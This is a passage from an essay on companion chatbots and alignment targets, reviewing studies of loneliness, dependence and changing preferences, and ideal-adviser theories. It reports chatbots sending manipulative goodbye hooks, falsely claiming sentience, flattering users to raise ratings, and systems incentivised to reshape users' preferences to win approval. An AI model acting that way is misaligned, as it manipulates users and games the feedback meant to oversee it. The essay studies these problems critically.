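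Users who came mainly for companionship had lower wellbeing than others who used chatbots equally intensively. The gap was about as large as the one between single people and everyone else in the same analysis. Companionship use was also associated with lower wellbeing when the researchers identified it from users' descriptions or their chats. But the survey took place at one point in time, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that people with low wellbeing may be more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot and to use it intensively.

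Heavy use in general had the opposite association in the survey data, with more intensive users reporting higher wellbeing. This seems to conflict with the finding by Fang and colleagues, but the two teams measured different things. The intensity scale in the Character.AI survey covered how often people used chatbots, how much chatbots were part of their daily routine, and how proud they were to use them. A high scorer may therefore simply like chatbots rather than be unable to stop using them.

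In the regressions by Zhang and colleagues, companionship use was associated with about the same drop in wellbeing whatever the size of a person's social network. People with small networks were more likely to seek companionship and had lower wellbeing overall, but the regressions don't support the conclusion that chatbots do them the most harm. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes the study in roughly that way, linking intense use by people with small networks to poor wellbeing.

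For intensity of use, the pattern reverses. The coefficients imply that the positive association between intensive use and wellbeing was 0.36 for people whose networks were one standard deviation smaller than average and 0.14 for those whose networks were one standard deviation larger. Zhang and colleagues instead suggest that heavy chatbot use may weaken the benefits of offline friends. Both interpretations fit the numbers equally well, so this kind of survey can't show which is right.

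### Following people over time

Tracking which change comes first can help address reverse causation. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. They found effects in both directions, depending on how they measured loneliness. With a single question about emotional isolation, increased use of social chatbots predicted increased loneliness. With a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

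Both results could be right. The broader measure is more stable, so a small change might take longer than a year to show up in it. A single question may pick up a passing feeling that never turns into anything worse, or it may be a noisier measure. Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory.

Knowing which change came first also doesn't rule out a common cause. If someone's marriage starts to fail in March, they might talk to a chatbot more in April and feel much lonelier by July. Their chatbot use would then predict their loneliness without contributing to it.

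Some people say they are content with their chatbot relationship, which is also evidence. *The Imitation of Intimacy* (Masterson, Ye and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 50 people in an intimate relationship with a chatbot, 50 with a long-distance human partner and 50 with a partner nearby. It found no significant difference in satisfaction between the groups after accounting for intimacy, age and loneliness.

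The adjustment for intimacy matters because intimacy strongly predicted satisfaction and chatbot users reported less of it, at 5.70 on a seven-point scale compared with 6.16 and 6.18 in the two human groups. So the survey shows that chatbot users and people with human partners tend to be about equally satisfied if they feel equally intimate. With 50 people in each group, the survey could also have missed a moderate difference, and anyone who had been unhappy with a chatbot and left would not have been surveyed.

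### Is it dependence?

Daily chatbot use counts as emotional dependence only if the reliance is hard to give up or displaces other support. Ruth's two hours a night might be a habit she could easily drop, or she might be unable to get to sleep without them.

Fang and colleagues measured emotional dependence directly and found that the type of chatbot or conversation they assigned had no significant effect on it. People who used the chatbot for longer were more dependent, but cause and effect are even harder to separate here than with loneliness, because long use is part of what people mean by dependence. OpenAI adds that negative effects were more likely among people with a stronger tendency towards attachment in relationships and those who saw the AI as a friend that could fit into their personal life. Both may be useful warning signs, even if they don't show what causes the effects.

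After the student experiment ended, a third of those paired with another student exchanged contact details, while very few of those paired with Sam kept texting it. Two weeks with a kind and attentive chatbot didn't make most students dependent on it. But they hadn't chosen Sam, most weren't very lonely, and its designers had no commercial reason to bring them back. Companies with commercial apps do have such a reason, and some of their apps already send manipulative messages when users say goodbye.

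The French finding that people ate more dinners alone is relevant to the other half of the definition, the displacement of other support. It doesn't show dependence, because people can see less of their friends without relying on a chatbot instead. The British trial by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues comes closer to showing the first half, since it found that wanting and liking diverged over four weeks.

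Researchers also disagree about what to call the problem. A 2026 review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* questions whether "attachment" and "addiction" are the right labels. Both can mislead. "Addiction" suggests a loss of control and continued use despite harm, but a questionnaire that counts frequent use and fondness as symptoms would also classify devoted dog owners as addicted. "Attachment" doesn't suggest a problem at all, since most attachments are healthy.

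A better test would be to ask regular users to stop for a few weeks and record how many manage it, how they feel and whom they turn to instead. Fréget and colleagues planned a related measure, asking people how much they would have to be paid to give up personal use of AI for a week. Their answers would show how much they value using AI but not why. Ruth might ask for a lot of money because she can't cope without her chatbot or because it does her a lot of good.

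### How an average can hide serious harm

If 5% of users became lonelier by a full standard deviation and nobody else changed, average loneliness would rise by 0.05 standard deviations, less than even the French trial could reliably detect. If the other 95% each became less lonely by 0.06 standard deviations, the average would improve slightly. So a trial could find no average effect even if one user in twenty were seriously harmed.

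Guingrich and Graziano found that people with a stronger desire to connect tended to see Replika as more humanlike, and that those who saw it that way reported a greater impact on their relationships with family and friends. Their measure of impact recorded how far an answer was from neutral, so a large benefit and a large harm received the same score. The finding may help identify people whom a chatbot will affect strongly, but it doesn't show whether the effect will be good or bad.

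Among the chats donated to Zhang and colleagues in which people disclosed a lot about themselves, 60.8% involved emotional distress and 18% involved suicidal thoughts. Some of these may have been role-play, which is common on Character.AI. But when millions of people confide in a chatbot, some of them will be in crisis, and an unsuitable reply could then do far more harm than usual.

Parents of teenagers who died by suicide have sued Character.AI and OpenAI, alleging that the chatbots contributed to their children's deaths. A suicide usually has several causes, so these allegations can't establish what would have happened without the chatbot. They also can't show how common such cases are. But four-week trials of mostly healthy adults can't rule out such cases either, because even a trial with 12,000 people would be unlikely to include one such death.

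### What the argument can assume

The second step of the argument against preference satisfaction is that getting what they want from a chatbot leaves some users worse off. The French trial supports this more directly than any survey. If a month of personal conversations with AI raised average loneliness, at least some participants must have ended up lonelier than they would otherwise have been. This is compatible with the relief people report, since someone can feel better after every conversation and still be lonelier at the end of the month.

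This is still one trial, and its control group did not spend time each day on their personal problems. If a trial with a better comparison found no effect, that would be a good reason to doubt this result. Long-term harm is plausible, and Folk and Dunn's year-long data give it some support, but no one has randomly assigned people to use a companion chatbot for six months. The evidence for dependence is weaker still, and there is only tentative evidence about which users face the greatest risk. A critic who uses Ruth as an example can therefore say that a month of such conversations might well have made her lonelier, but has to treat the lost friends and the six-month decline as a hypothesis.

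## Are users of companion chatbots getting what they want?

A preferentist who accepts that chatbots leave some users worse off can still blame the developers for measuring the wrong thing and argue that the apps never satisfied their users' preferences.

This defence works well against minutes of use and fairly well against ratings, but it has problems when the chatbot changes what its user wants.

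### Using a chatbot more than you want to

*The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) describes a Reddit user who keeps deleting Character.AI, reinstalling it when the urge comes back and feeling guilty after each relapse. Teenagers describe the same cycle in *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025), and in 36 of the accounts (11%) they asked for advice on how to quit. People who can't stop are more likely to post about it, so this percentage is weak evidence about users in general. But even a few clear cases refute the claim that use always reveals preference.

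Behaviour alone can't show whether someone who deletes the app and then reinstalls it prefers to have it or to be without it. A defender of revealed preference might answer that deleting the app is a choice, but reinstalling it is a choice too. A company that counts hours of use in effect treats the reinstallation as what the person prefers.

Some people don't know how often they use a chatbot for a particular purpose. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) analysed 140,000 prompts donated by 52 people and showed each of them how often they had asked a chatbot to settle subjective personal questions, such as whether to quit a job. The participants had underestimated how often they did this, and many were dissatisfied when they saw the figures and resolved to do it less. A habit is hard to treat as someone's considered preference if they didn't know how extensive it was.

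Conversations can also run long because of things users would not ask for. According to *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), conversations went on for more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, and more than 50% longer after the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience. Users who were already absorbed may have prompted these messages, so the messages may not have caused the extra length. But a developer who used conversation length as a training reward would reinforce the false claims either way.

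### How more use can mean less value

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models this problem mathematically for social media. It compares a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing a guest empty it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping that someone would take them away.

Their user has an impulsive self and a considered self, and goes through a series of items. For a companion chatbot, an item could be one exchange of messages. If an exchange appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes straight on to the next. Otherwise the considered self decides whether to stay. The considered self also decides whether to open the app in the first place. Four quantities determine what happens:

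- v is the average value of an exchange to the considered self while it is still interested.
- W is the value of spending the same time on something else.
- q is the probability, after each exchange, that the considered self still wants more.
- p is the probability that an exchange hooks the impulsive self, which they call "moreishness".

The considered self stays interested for 1/(1 − q) exchanges on average and gains v − W from each. The impulsive self then keeps the user there for a further p/(1 − p) exchanges, which provide nothing and cost W each. So for anyone who opens the app,

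average length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.9 for Ruth. The table shows what happens as the developer makes the chatbot more moreish and changes nothing else.

| Moreishness (p) | Exchanges per session | Net value to Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 (she no longer opens the app) |

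Ruth uses the chatbot most at exactly the point where its value to her reaches zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this always happens when only moreishness varies. If the chatbot becomes any more moreish, she quits abruptly, which would baffle a company that had watched her sessions get longer.

The developer could instead have made the conversations interesting for longer. Raising q to about 0.93, with no moreishness, also produces sessions of 14 exchanges, but they are worth 7 to Ruth instead of 1. The company can't distinguish these two cases by session length. Moreishness isn't always bad, because exchanges that hook the impulsive self may also be more valuable. In that case, use and value rise together up to a point.

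The company in the model doesn't seek profit and only wants to make its users happy. It fails because it infers their happiness from their behaviour. This supports the preferentist's complaint about bad measurement, but it also means a non-profit companion app could make the same mistake.

However, the model doesn't fully explain Ruth's case. In the model, a user's considered self knows what a visit is worth on average and stays away if that value is negative. Anyone who keeps coming back is therefore at least as well off as they would be without the app, even if a better app would serve them more. The model can explain wasted evenings and regret, but not how a user could end up worse off than if she had never downloaded the app.

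One reason is that Kleinberg and colleagues hold W fixed and leave out how past use can change the value of later use. Suppose Ruth skips the club so often that her friends stop inviting her, and the value of her alternatives falls from 1 to 0.5. With moreishness at 0.8, the net value of a session rises from 1 to 8 because her alternatives have got worse, although the conversations are the same as before.

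The model also contains a value judgement, because Kleinberg and colleagues treat the considered self's preferences as the person's actual preferences. Most people would agree with this about potato chips, but a spontaneous evening is not always a mistake, and some people plan their lives too strictly. A preferentist who adopts this model is deciding which of a person's wants should have authority, rather than inferring preferences from choices.

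### Wanting something without liking it

People may also keep doing something they no longer enjoy. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, trace the distinction between liking and wanting to experiments on the brain chemical dopamine. Rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in certain brain regions never sought food, yet still showed normal signs of pleasure when researchers put a sweet solution in their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made other rats pursue food more without making them like it more. Robinson and Berridge argue that repeated drug use can make this system over-responsive in vulnerable people, who then want the drug more and more even if they like it no better and sincerely wish to quit.

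In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine and another for salt water. They said both buttons were worthless but kept pressing the cocaine button more. Judged by their choices, they preferred the cocaine. But they didn't enjoy it or even know they were choosing it, so it is hard to see why an AI aligned with them should give them more.

These findings are about drugs and don't show that chatbots affect the brain in the same way. But researchers can test whether liking and wanting diverge among chatbot users without making any claim about dopamine.

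### Four weeks with a relationship-seeking chatbot

Kirk and colleagues ran that test in their British trial. To vary how strongly a chatbot seeks a relationship while keeping everything else the same, they used a steering vector, which is a set of numbers added to a language model's internal activations as it produces a reply. They chose this over an instruction to be friendly, which is imprecise and which users can override by asking the chatbot to behave differently. They trained the vector on pairs of contrasting replies, so that adding it made Llama-3.1-70B seek a relationship and subtracting it made the model avoid one. The relationship-seeking replies included humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and expressions of investment in the user.

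The researchers multiplied the vector by −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 to get five strengths. In a preliminary study, the 297 participants saw the chatbot as more relationship-seeking at each higher strength, and its replies stayed coherent. The researchers then randomly assigned each of the 2,028 British adults to one strength, and the adults talked with the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They were also randomly assigned to discuss either personal and emotional matters or UK policy, and to use a chatbot that did or did not remember earlier conversations. A separate group of 1,506 people had one session and answered further questions about a month later.

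After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot on scales from 0 to 100. At first, they rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because participants had come to find the relationship-seeking chatbots less engaging and the others more engaging. They never found the relationship-seeking chatbots significantly more helpful.

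Wanting, by contrast, increased. Each week, participants rated how sad they felt that their conversations were over, which the researchers call separation distress. It averaged 6 points higher with a relationship-seeking chatbot. It rose by about 2 points a week across the whole trial, and faster among people with relationship-seeking chatbots, even though all groups felt less understood as the weeks passed. Relationship-seeking chatbots also raised people's stated likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future by about 6 points, and discussing personal matters raised it by 7.5. A single session had no detectable effect on that likelihood a month later.

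Most of these effects peaked at a strength of 0.5, and full strength put some people off. The researchers also scored 100 commercial and open models and found that the median model released in 2025 matched a strength of 0.28, a little over halfway from the unsteered model to that peak.

Averages can conceal different kinds of user, so the researchers looked at how each person's liking and wanting changed over the month:

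| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| **Liking fell** | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The researchers regard the 23% who wanted the AI more while liking it less as showing signs of dependence. They compared the groups using the number needed to harm, which is how many people must be exposed to something for one more of them to have a bad outcome. The number was 23 for relationship-seeking chatbots compared with relationship-avoiding ones, a difference in risk of about 4 percentage points. Discussing personal matters with a relationship-seeking chatbot was the closest condition in the trial to using a real companion app. The number for people who did this was 11, a difference of about 9 points, compared with people who discussed politics with a relationship-avoiding chatbot.

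"Harm" is a strong word for what the trial measured. It classified people by the direction of their trends, so a slight change could put someone in the dependent group. Much of the rise in separation distress came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, and people can be sad to lose something without being dependent on it. The trial shows that wanting and liking diverged for a substantial minority, but we can't conclude that 23% of users became dependent.

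The conversations had no discernible benefit for psychosocial health, a combined measure of mood, wellbeing, loneliness and social connection. People felt slightly better (by 2.5 points) after talking to a relationship-seeking chatbot than after talking to a relationship-avoiding one, but this effect faded over the month. Participants who discussed personal matters ended the trial with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. Compared with people who had only one session, the politics group was better off and the personal group was no worse off. The researchers suggest that personal conversations took up time that people could have used better. But they did not randomly assign people to four weeks or a single session, so the comparison between those groups is weaker evidence than the others.

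The sample also represented the general population, and most participants had not sought out a companion. Their daily sessions were much shorter than Ruth's two hours, and heavy users might respond quite differently. The researchers paid participants £12 an hour, so we can't tell from the trial who would have come back without pay.

### Are ratings any better?

The trial gives preferentists a reason to distrust ratings as well as minutes of use. Developers usually collect ratings after a single interaction, when relationship-seeking chatbots have their largest advantage. Relying on first-session ratings would have led them to overestimate the advantage at the end of the month nearly threefold.

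Thumbs-up ratings from real use have a similar problem. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations in which a chatbot might distort their beliefs, value judgements or actions. When the chatbot had actually distorted a user's value judgements or actions, thumbs-up ratings were well below average, and users often expressed regret. But when it had distorted their beliefs, ratings stayed above average, perhaps because people who believe something false see no reason to complain.

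So a preferentist might want to ask people later. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to promote wellbeing, recommends measuring delayed outcomes such as regret and progress towards goals, and judging a whole series of conversations instead of isolated replies. Asking Ruth at the end of the month would reveal whether she had tired of the chatbot, but not necessarily whether it had changed what she cares about.

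### Whose preferences count when preferences change?

The rise in demand for future companionship in the British trial suggests that such change happens. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) found more evidence of it in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*. They asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Talking to the AI made people more willing to choose an AI next time, even if they had originally asked for a human. In a 28-day study of 981 people, daily conversations also shifted preferences towards AI and away from humans, but only when they turned personal. This study has the same number of participants, length and topics as the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, so it is probably a new analysis of the same people and not independent evidence.

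A change like this need not be bad. Someone who tries an AI and finds it helpful has learned something. But it makes preference satisfaction ambiguous, as *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) explains. The paper replaces the usual fixed reward function with one that depends on the person's state of mind, including their beliefs, emotions and preferences, and lets the AI's actions change that state. The same evening can then get a different score under Ruth's state of mind in January than under her state of mind in June.

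Whether users are getting what they want depends greatly on whom we ask. Suppose Ruth could spend four weeks with either of two chatbots. The warm one persuades her to stay in and talk for two hours on all 28 evenings. The plain one encourages her to go to the club once a week and talks to her for an hour on the other 24 evenings. At the start, she values an evening with either chatbot at 1 point and an evening at the club at 10. By her initial values, four weeks with the warm chatbot are worth 28 points, and four weeks with the plain one are worth 24 + 40 = 64.

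Now suppose the warm chatbot gradually changes her standards, so that she values a chatbot evening at 3 and a club evening at 2. By her new standards, the warm month is worth 84 and the plain month is worth 72 + 8 = 80.

| Way of comparing the months | Warm chatbot | Plain chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| First-session rating, out of 100 | 80 | 70 |
| Total minutes | 3,360 | 1,440 |
| End-of-month judgement, if her standards stay the same | 28 | 64 |
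| End-of-month judgement, if the warm chatbot has changed her standards | 84 | 80 |

If Ruth's standards stay the same, she rates the warm chatbot higher and spends more time with it, but at the end of the month she judges the plain one better. The preferentist has this kind of case in mind when blaming bad measurement. If her standards change, she sincerely approves of the warm chatbot at the end of the month. The developer can then measure her preferences perfectly and still not know which chatbot is aligned with her, because she would have judged them differently at the start of the month.

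Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing whose preferences count and find serious problems with all of them. One of the eight uses the person's final preferences. Each month would then get the score Ruth gives it when it ends, 84 for the warm month and 64 for the plain one, so the AI would have an incentive to make her easier to please. Carroll and colleagues think standard training on human feedback resembles this approach, because people judge a reply after it has affected them.

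Using her initial preferences would favour the plain chatbot here, but it would also hold her to those preferences if she later changed her mind for good reasons. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a therapy chatbot that learns what a client wants while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and then keeps encouraging those patterns.

A third option is to score each evening by the preferences Ruth has that evening. If her standards change after two weeks, the warm chatbot scores 14 for those two weeks and 42 for the next two. Its total of 56 is below the plain chatbot's 64, but after six weeks it leads by 98 to 96, and its lead keeps growing. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that if a changed person would give higher scores on average than the unchanged person ever could, a system that plans far enough ahead will have an incentive to change them. Planning over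 a shorter period can remove that incentive, but it can also leave out the long-term harm from tricks such as clickbait.

They also propose a more cautious rule, which permits only what every version of the person would consider at least as good as having no AI. Suppose Ruth, without a chatbot, would go to the club once a week and watch television on the other evenings, which she values at zero. By her original standards a month of this is worth 40, so the warm chatbot, at 28, fails. The plain chatbot passes by both sets of standards. But the rule often permits nothing. If some version of Ruth would resent being told to go to the club, the plain chatbot might fail too.

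One objection is that the warm chatbot manipulated Ruth, so her new preferences shouldn't count. This seems right, but defending it requires explaining which influences on a person's preferences are legitimate.

A friend who gets Ruth interested in jazz also changes what she wants, and few people would object. Carroll and colleagues point out that a harmful influence and a welcome one can have the same mathematical structure, so we can't tell them apart by the scores alone.

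A preferentist could look for the answer in Ruth's preferences about her own preferences. Perhaps she would hate to become someone who doesn't miss her friends. *Constructive Alignment* develops this idea by separating short-term wants from goals, identity and values, and asks whether people reflectively endorse how their preferences develop. This helps if Ruth's values stay the same while her wants change. If the chatbot changes her values too, the preferentist must again choose between the preferences of the earlier and the later Ruth.

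For a similar reason, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard informed preferences as only a partial solution. If Ruth's preferences drift, or adapt to an addictive environment, her later preferences are no better informed than her earlier ones. Averaging over her past, present and future selves doesn't solve this, because someone still has to decide how much weight to give each one.

### Which versions survive

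One version of preference satisfaction infers what people want from how much they use a product. It fails for companion chatbots because some people keep reinstalling an app they are trying to quit, whether or not the app makes them lonelier. Immediate ratings are somewhat better because they record what someone thinks of a conversation, but they overstate the lasting appeal of relationship-seeking chatbots and can reward replies that people later regret. Neither usage nor immediate ratings are a good enough alignment target for a companion chatbot.

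The apps do satisfy some preferences. Many users want comfort at the end of a bad day and get it. In the British trial, the largest group came to both like and want the chatbot more, and those two trends give no reason to think they were mistaken.

Preference satisfaction could be judged by what people think, on reflection, after months of use. This test works when their standards stay the same, and a chatbot that Ruth comes to regret would fail it. The test becomes unreliable when the chatbot has shaped the person's judgement. Researchers have so far measured modest shifts, around 6 points out of 100 in the British trial, but these came from a few minutes of conversation a day.

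This evidence doesn't bear on idealized preferences, because none of these products was trained to satisfy them. But a preferentist who appeals to idealized preferences instead loses much of what made preferences an attractive target, since developers can't observe idealized ones in choices and ratings. They need some other way to find out what Ruth would want, and a reason to trust one version of her over another.

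## How would an idealized-preference target judge a companion chatbot?

The chatbot that kept Ruth at home would fail an idealized-preference target if a well-informed Ruth would have wanted her to go to the club. Many of the tricks that companion apps use to hold people's attention would also fail, whether or not they make anyone lonelier. However, philosophers disagree about whether the idea of a fully informed version of a person makes sense, and developers have no reliable way to find out what that person would say.

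### From informed desire to an ideal adviser

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick tied a person's good to what they would desire if they had a "perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual", of getting it. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) quotes this passage and builds on it. Ruth may know that friendships take months to form, but Sidgwick's forecast would also let her feel in advance what it is like to have a friend bring her soup when she is ill.

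In 1979, Richard Brandt turned the idea into a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy, which requires no therapist. Under his definition, quoted in Murphy (1999), a person thinks clearly and repeatedly about the facts relevant to a desire, and the desire is irrational if it can't survive this. Ruth's desire to stay in on club nights would be irrational in this sense if it faded once she had thought often and vividly about what she was missing.

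But being informed can itself change what a person wants. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a blog post co-written by crazy88, gives the example of someone who wants to see a film. Looking up the session times would help them, but their fully informed self has no desire to look them up because it already knows the times.

Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) avoids this by making the informed person an adviser. For an actual person, A, Railton imagines A+, who has the same history but knows all the facts about A's body, mind and circumstances and reasons without error. He then asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were to find himself in A's position. In his example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie-Plus knows that Lonnie is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse, so he would want Lonnie to want clear fluids instead.

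Rosati (1995) calls theories of this kind "Ideal Advisor" accounts. Their common form is roughly this:

x is good for A if an improved version of A would want the actual A to want x.

Railton offers this as an account of what is good for a person. It becomes an alignment target when a developer adds that an AI should help A get x. Railton holds that facts about Lonnie's body and situation make the fluids good for him, not the adviser's opinion. The adviser is a way of working out what those facts imply.

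*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed a related standard for a superintelligent AI acting on behalf of humanity. In one example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Fred has decided on box A, but what he wants, in the sense Yudkowsky calls volition, is box B. Humanity's coherent extrapolated volition is what we would wish for if we knew more, thought faster, were more like the people we wish we were and "had grown up farther together". The AI would act on these wishes only where they agree strongly enough. Agreement between people hardly matters for a chatbot with one user, but most of the rest of the standard can apply to Ruth.

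Yudkowsky explains the clause about growing up together by saying that people develop through contact with each other, so the AI should not predict the person you would become if you made your decisions alone in a padded cell. A prediction of what Ruth would want should therefore include people who argue with her and need things from her, rather than five more years of nightly conversations with a chatbot. Yudkowsky also allows the prediction to leave out influences that aren't worth including, such as the most appealing trash television. Somebody would have to decide whether the chatbot is one of those influences or closer to good company.

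### What the adviser would tell Ruth

Suppose it is seven o'clock on a club night, three months after Ruth moved. Her adviser, Ruth-Plus, knows several things that Ruth does not:

- The developer trained the chatbot on replies that kept people talking, so its enthusiasm for another hour is no sign that another hour would do Ruth good.
- Ruth has talked to it for about 180 hours since she moved, roughly twice what she would guess.
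- The comfort she gets from a conversation is real, but it has usually gone by the next afternoon.
- Two people at the club like her. If she keeps going, one of them will probably be a close friend by the summer, after several evenings that she will find awkward.

Ruth-Plus then imagines being in Ruth's place, tired after work and nervous about walking into a room of people she barely knows, just as Lonnie-Plus considers how unpleasant Lonnie would find the clear fluids. Ruth-Plus is therefore unlikely to advise Ruth to delete the app. She might want Ruth to keep the conversations but make them shorter, and to go to the club tonight. She would also want Ruth to want to go. A chatbot that locked Ruth out on club nights would not make her want to go, and she might go to bed instead.

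Ruth-Plus's advice depends on the facts. If the people at the club were unkind, Ruth-Plus would suggest another club. If Ruth had always been happiest with little company, Ruth-Plus might see nothing wrong with her having fewer friends. The French trial suggests that daily personal conversations with AI make adults lonelier on average, but Ruth-Plus has to advise Ruth, who may respond differently.

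We can be more confident in the verdict on many engagement tricks because it doesn't depend on these details. For example, the "one more thing" reply to a goodbye works less well on people who notice that it is manipulative. Ruth-Plus always notices, and she has no reason to want Ruth kept in a conversation by a trick that works best when Ruth doesn't know its purpose. Flattery often fails by this standard for a similar reason, since many people who enjoy a compliment would enjoy it less if they knew that the chatbot gave it to raise its score.

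False beliefs about the chatbot itself matter too. *On the limits of idealized values*, an essay about this family of theories, describes Alfred, who wants his new puppy to be happy. The puppy is a simple robot without consciousness, and Alfred would stop caring about it in this way if he knew that. A chatbot that claims to be lonely without its user can cause the same mistake if it feels nothing. Ruth might stay up late to keep it company, but an informed Ruth would not want her to.

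High engagement can still satisfy an idealized-preference target. People also use a chatbot more when it becomes more useful to them, and an informed user would not object to that.

### How far a chatbot should act on the advice

Yudkowsky distinguishes extrapolations of a person's preferences by their distance from the actual person. At a short distance, you would readily agree with the conclusion once someone explained it; at a medium distance, you would need long education and argument first; and at a long distance, you would find it incomprehensible. He wants "do this" to lose authority with distance much faster than "don't do that". For companion chatbots, this supports a firm rule against hooking people who are trying to leave, and much more caution about steering Ruth towards a particular kind of social life.

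Yudkowsky also warns against extrapolating a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, because people are bad at it and too eager to run each other's lives. If Fred has heard a friend's argument and still disagrees, the friend should defer to him. He thinks a powerful genie needs different precautions and should not grant Fred a deadly wish just because Fred insists.

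A companion chatbot seems closer to the friend in this respect. It knows Ruth mainly through what she types, and its developer may profit if it reaches certain conclusions about what she wants. It can remind her that she meant to go to the club. If she says she has thought about it and would rather stay in, it shouldn't tell her that she really wants something else.

### The case for idealized preferences

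Idealization can explain what went wrong for Ruth without assuming that human friends are better than chatbots, because it appeals only to what she would want if she understood her situation. Railton accepts that people differ, and that some may need things for their flourishing that others find unappealing. He thinks denying this would be wishful thinking. A contented recluse and a homesick newcomer could therefore get different advice about the same app.

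The target can also count Ruth's wishes for friendship and belonging, because a preference doesn't have to be about one's own feelings. Ruth may want people who actually know her and would miss her, and just feeling that she has such people would not satisfy that preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that people's preferences are sometimes about other people, as when a parent wants a child to do well. They see preferences that depend on other people's preferences as a partial answer to the charge that preference matching ignores social life.

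Another advantage is that Ruth could come to accept the advice. Railton observes that if someone became vividly convinced that their informed self would not want them to want something, they would probably feel this as a reason not to act on the desire. The desire might persist, but they would have a stronger reason to resist it than a stranger's disapproval.

This is a good defence, but Ruth's case makes it look easier to apply than it is. We gave Ruth-Plus the facts, including that she would have made a friend by summer. For a real user, nobody knows what would have happened at the club, and some philosophers doubt that even perfect knowledge would produce a single answer.

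### Can one adviser compare two lives?

Ruth-Plus is supposed to know what each of Ruth's options would be like. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that this approach is unworkable. Part of his case is that you have to live some lives to understand them, and that living one can leave you unable to experience another as you otherwise would have. In his example, once you have experienced several possible first kisses, you can no longer find out what another would be like for someone who has never kissed anyone.

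Companionship may have the same problem. One version of Ruth might spend five years confiding mainly in a chatbot, and another might spend them among friends from the club. The first may find people slow and self-absorbed, while the second may find the chatbot hollow. An adviser has to appreciate both lives, but living either one would lead her to undervalue the other.

Sobel considers an adviser who lives each possible life in turn, with amnesia in between, and then recovers all the memories. The post by crazy88 and a co-author describes his doubts. Remembering a life may be very different from living it, and the process might drive the adviser mad. Informed versions of the same person at different ages might also disagree. Even a sane adviser, used to perfection, might think an ordinary person so limited that they would be better off dead.

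Gwern replies in *Against utilitarianism* that the argument depends on the premise that the standard must never err. That may be a fair requirement for a definition of a person's good, but a developer needs only a better estimate than one based on minutes of use or immediate ratings. The post similarly treats Yudkowsky's proposal as a way for an AI to learn what people value, which can be useful without being perfect.

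The post also suggests replacing the single adviser with a parliament, an idea inspired by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Several simulated versions of Ruth, developed along different paths, would vote on her choices and trade with one another. No single mind would have to live every life, but the result would depend on which versions were included. If most of them have spent years with the chatbot, they may vote for it.

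A comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, apparently by Yudkowsky, questions whether living a life makes someone the best judge of it. He says that if he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was a great idea, but he doesn't want an AI to treat that as a reason to give him any. Likewise, if Ruth became dependent, she might know best what dependence feels like and still be a poor guide to whether she should become dependent. However, this reply judges future lives by present values, so it has the same problem as before with people who change for good reasons.

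Sobel's objection is strong against comparisons between whole lives, such as decades with an AI partner and decades with a human one. It has little force against judgments about the farewell hook, or about the advice to go to a club Ruth has already attended. Many design decisions are similarly small, so a developer can make them without settling which life would be best.

### Would Ruth have reason to listen?

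Rosati doubts that the adviser's wishes would have authority over the actual person. Norlin (1995), in a review of her article, illustrates the problem with a person who freely points out their friends' faults. An adviser needs empathy to understand how this hurts the friends. But if the person has no empathy, it is unclear why they should care what an empathetic adviser wants, just as someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie because an imaginary version of them loves it.

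Ruth-Plus might need to be at ease with strangers to appreciate what the club could offer. Ruth is shy, and could object that the club would be good for Ruth-Plus but not for her.

Railton's version partly answers this by asking what Ruth-Plus would want if she were in Ruth's position, shyness included. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu replies to Rosati that a person's ideals are among their motivations. If Ruth would like to be someone who keeps up with her friends, the advice connects with something she already cares about. Sobel adds that a good doesn't have to feel alien just because you didn't know you would like it. Parents rely on this when they tell a child to try a new food.

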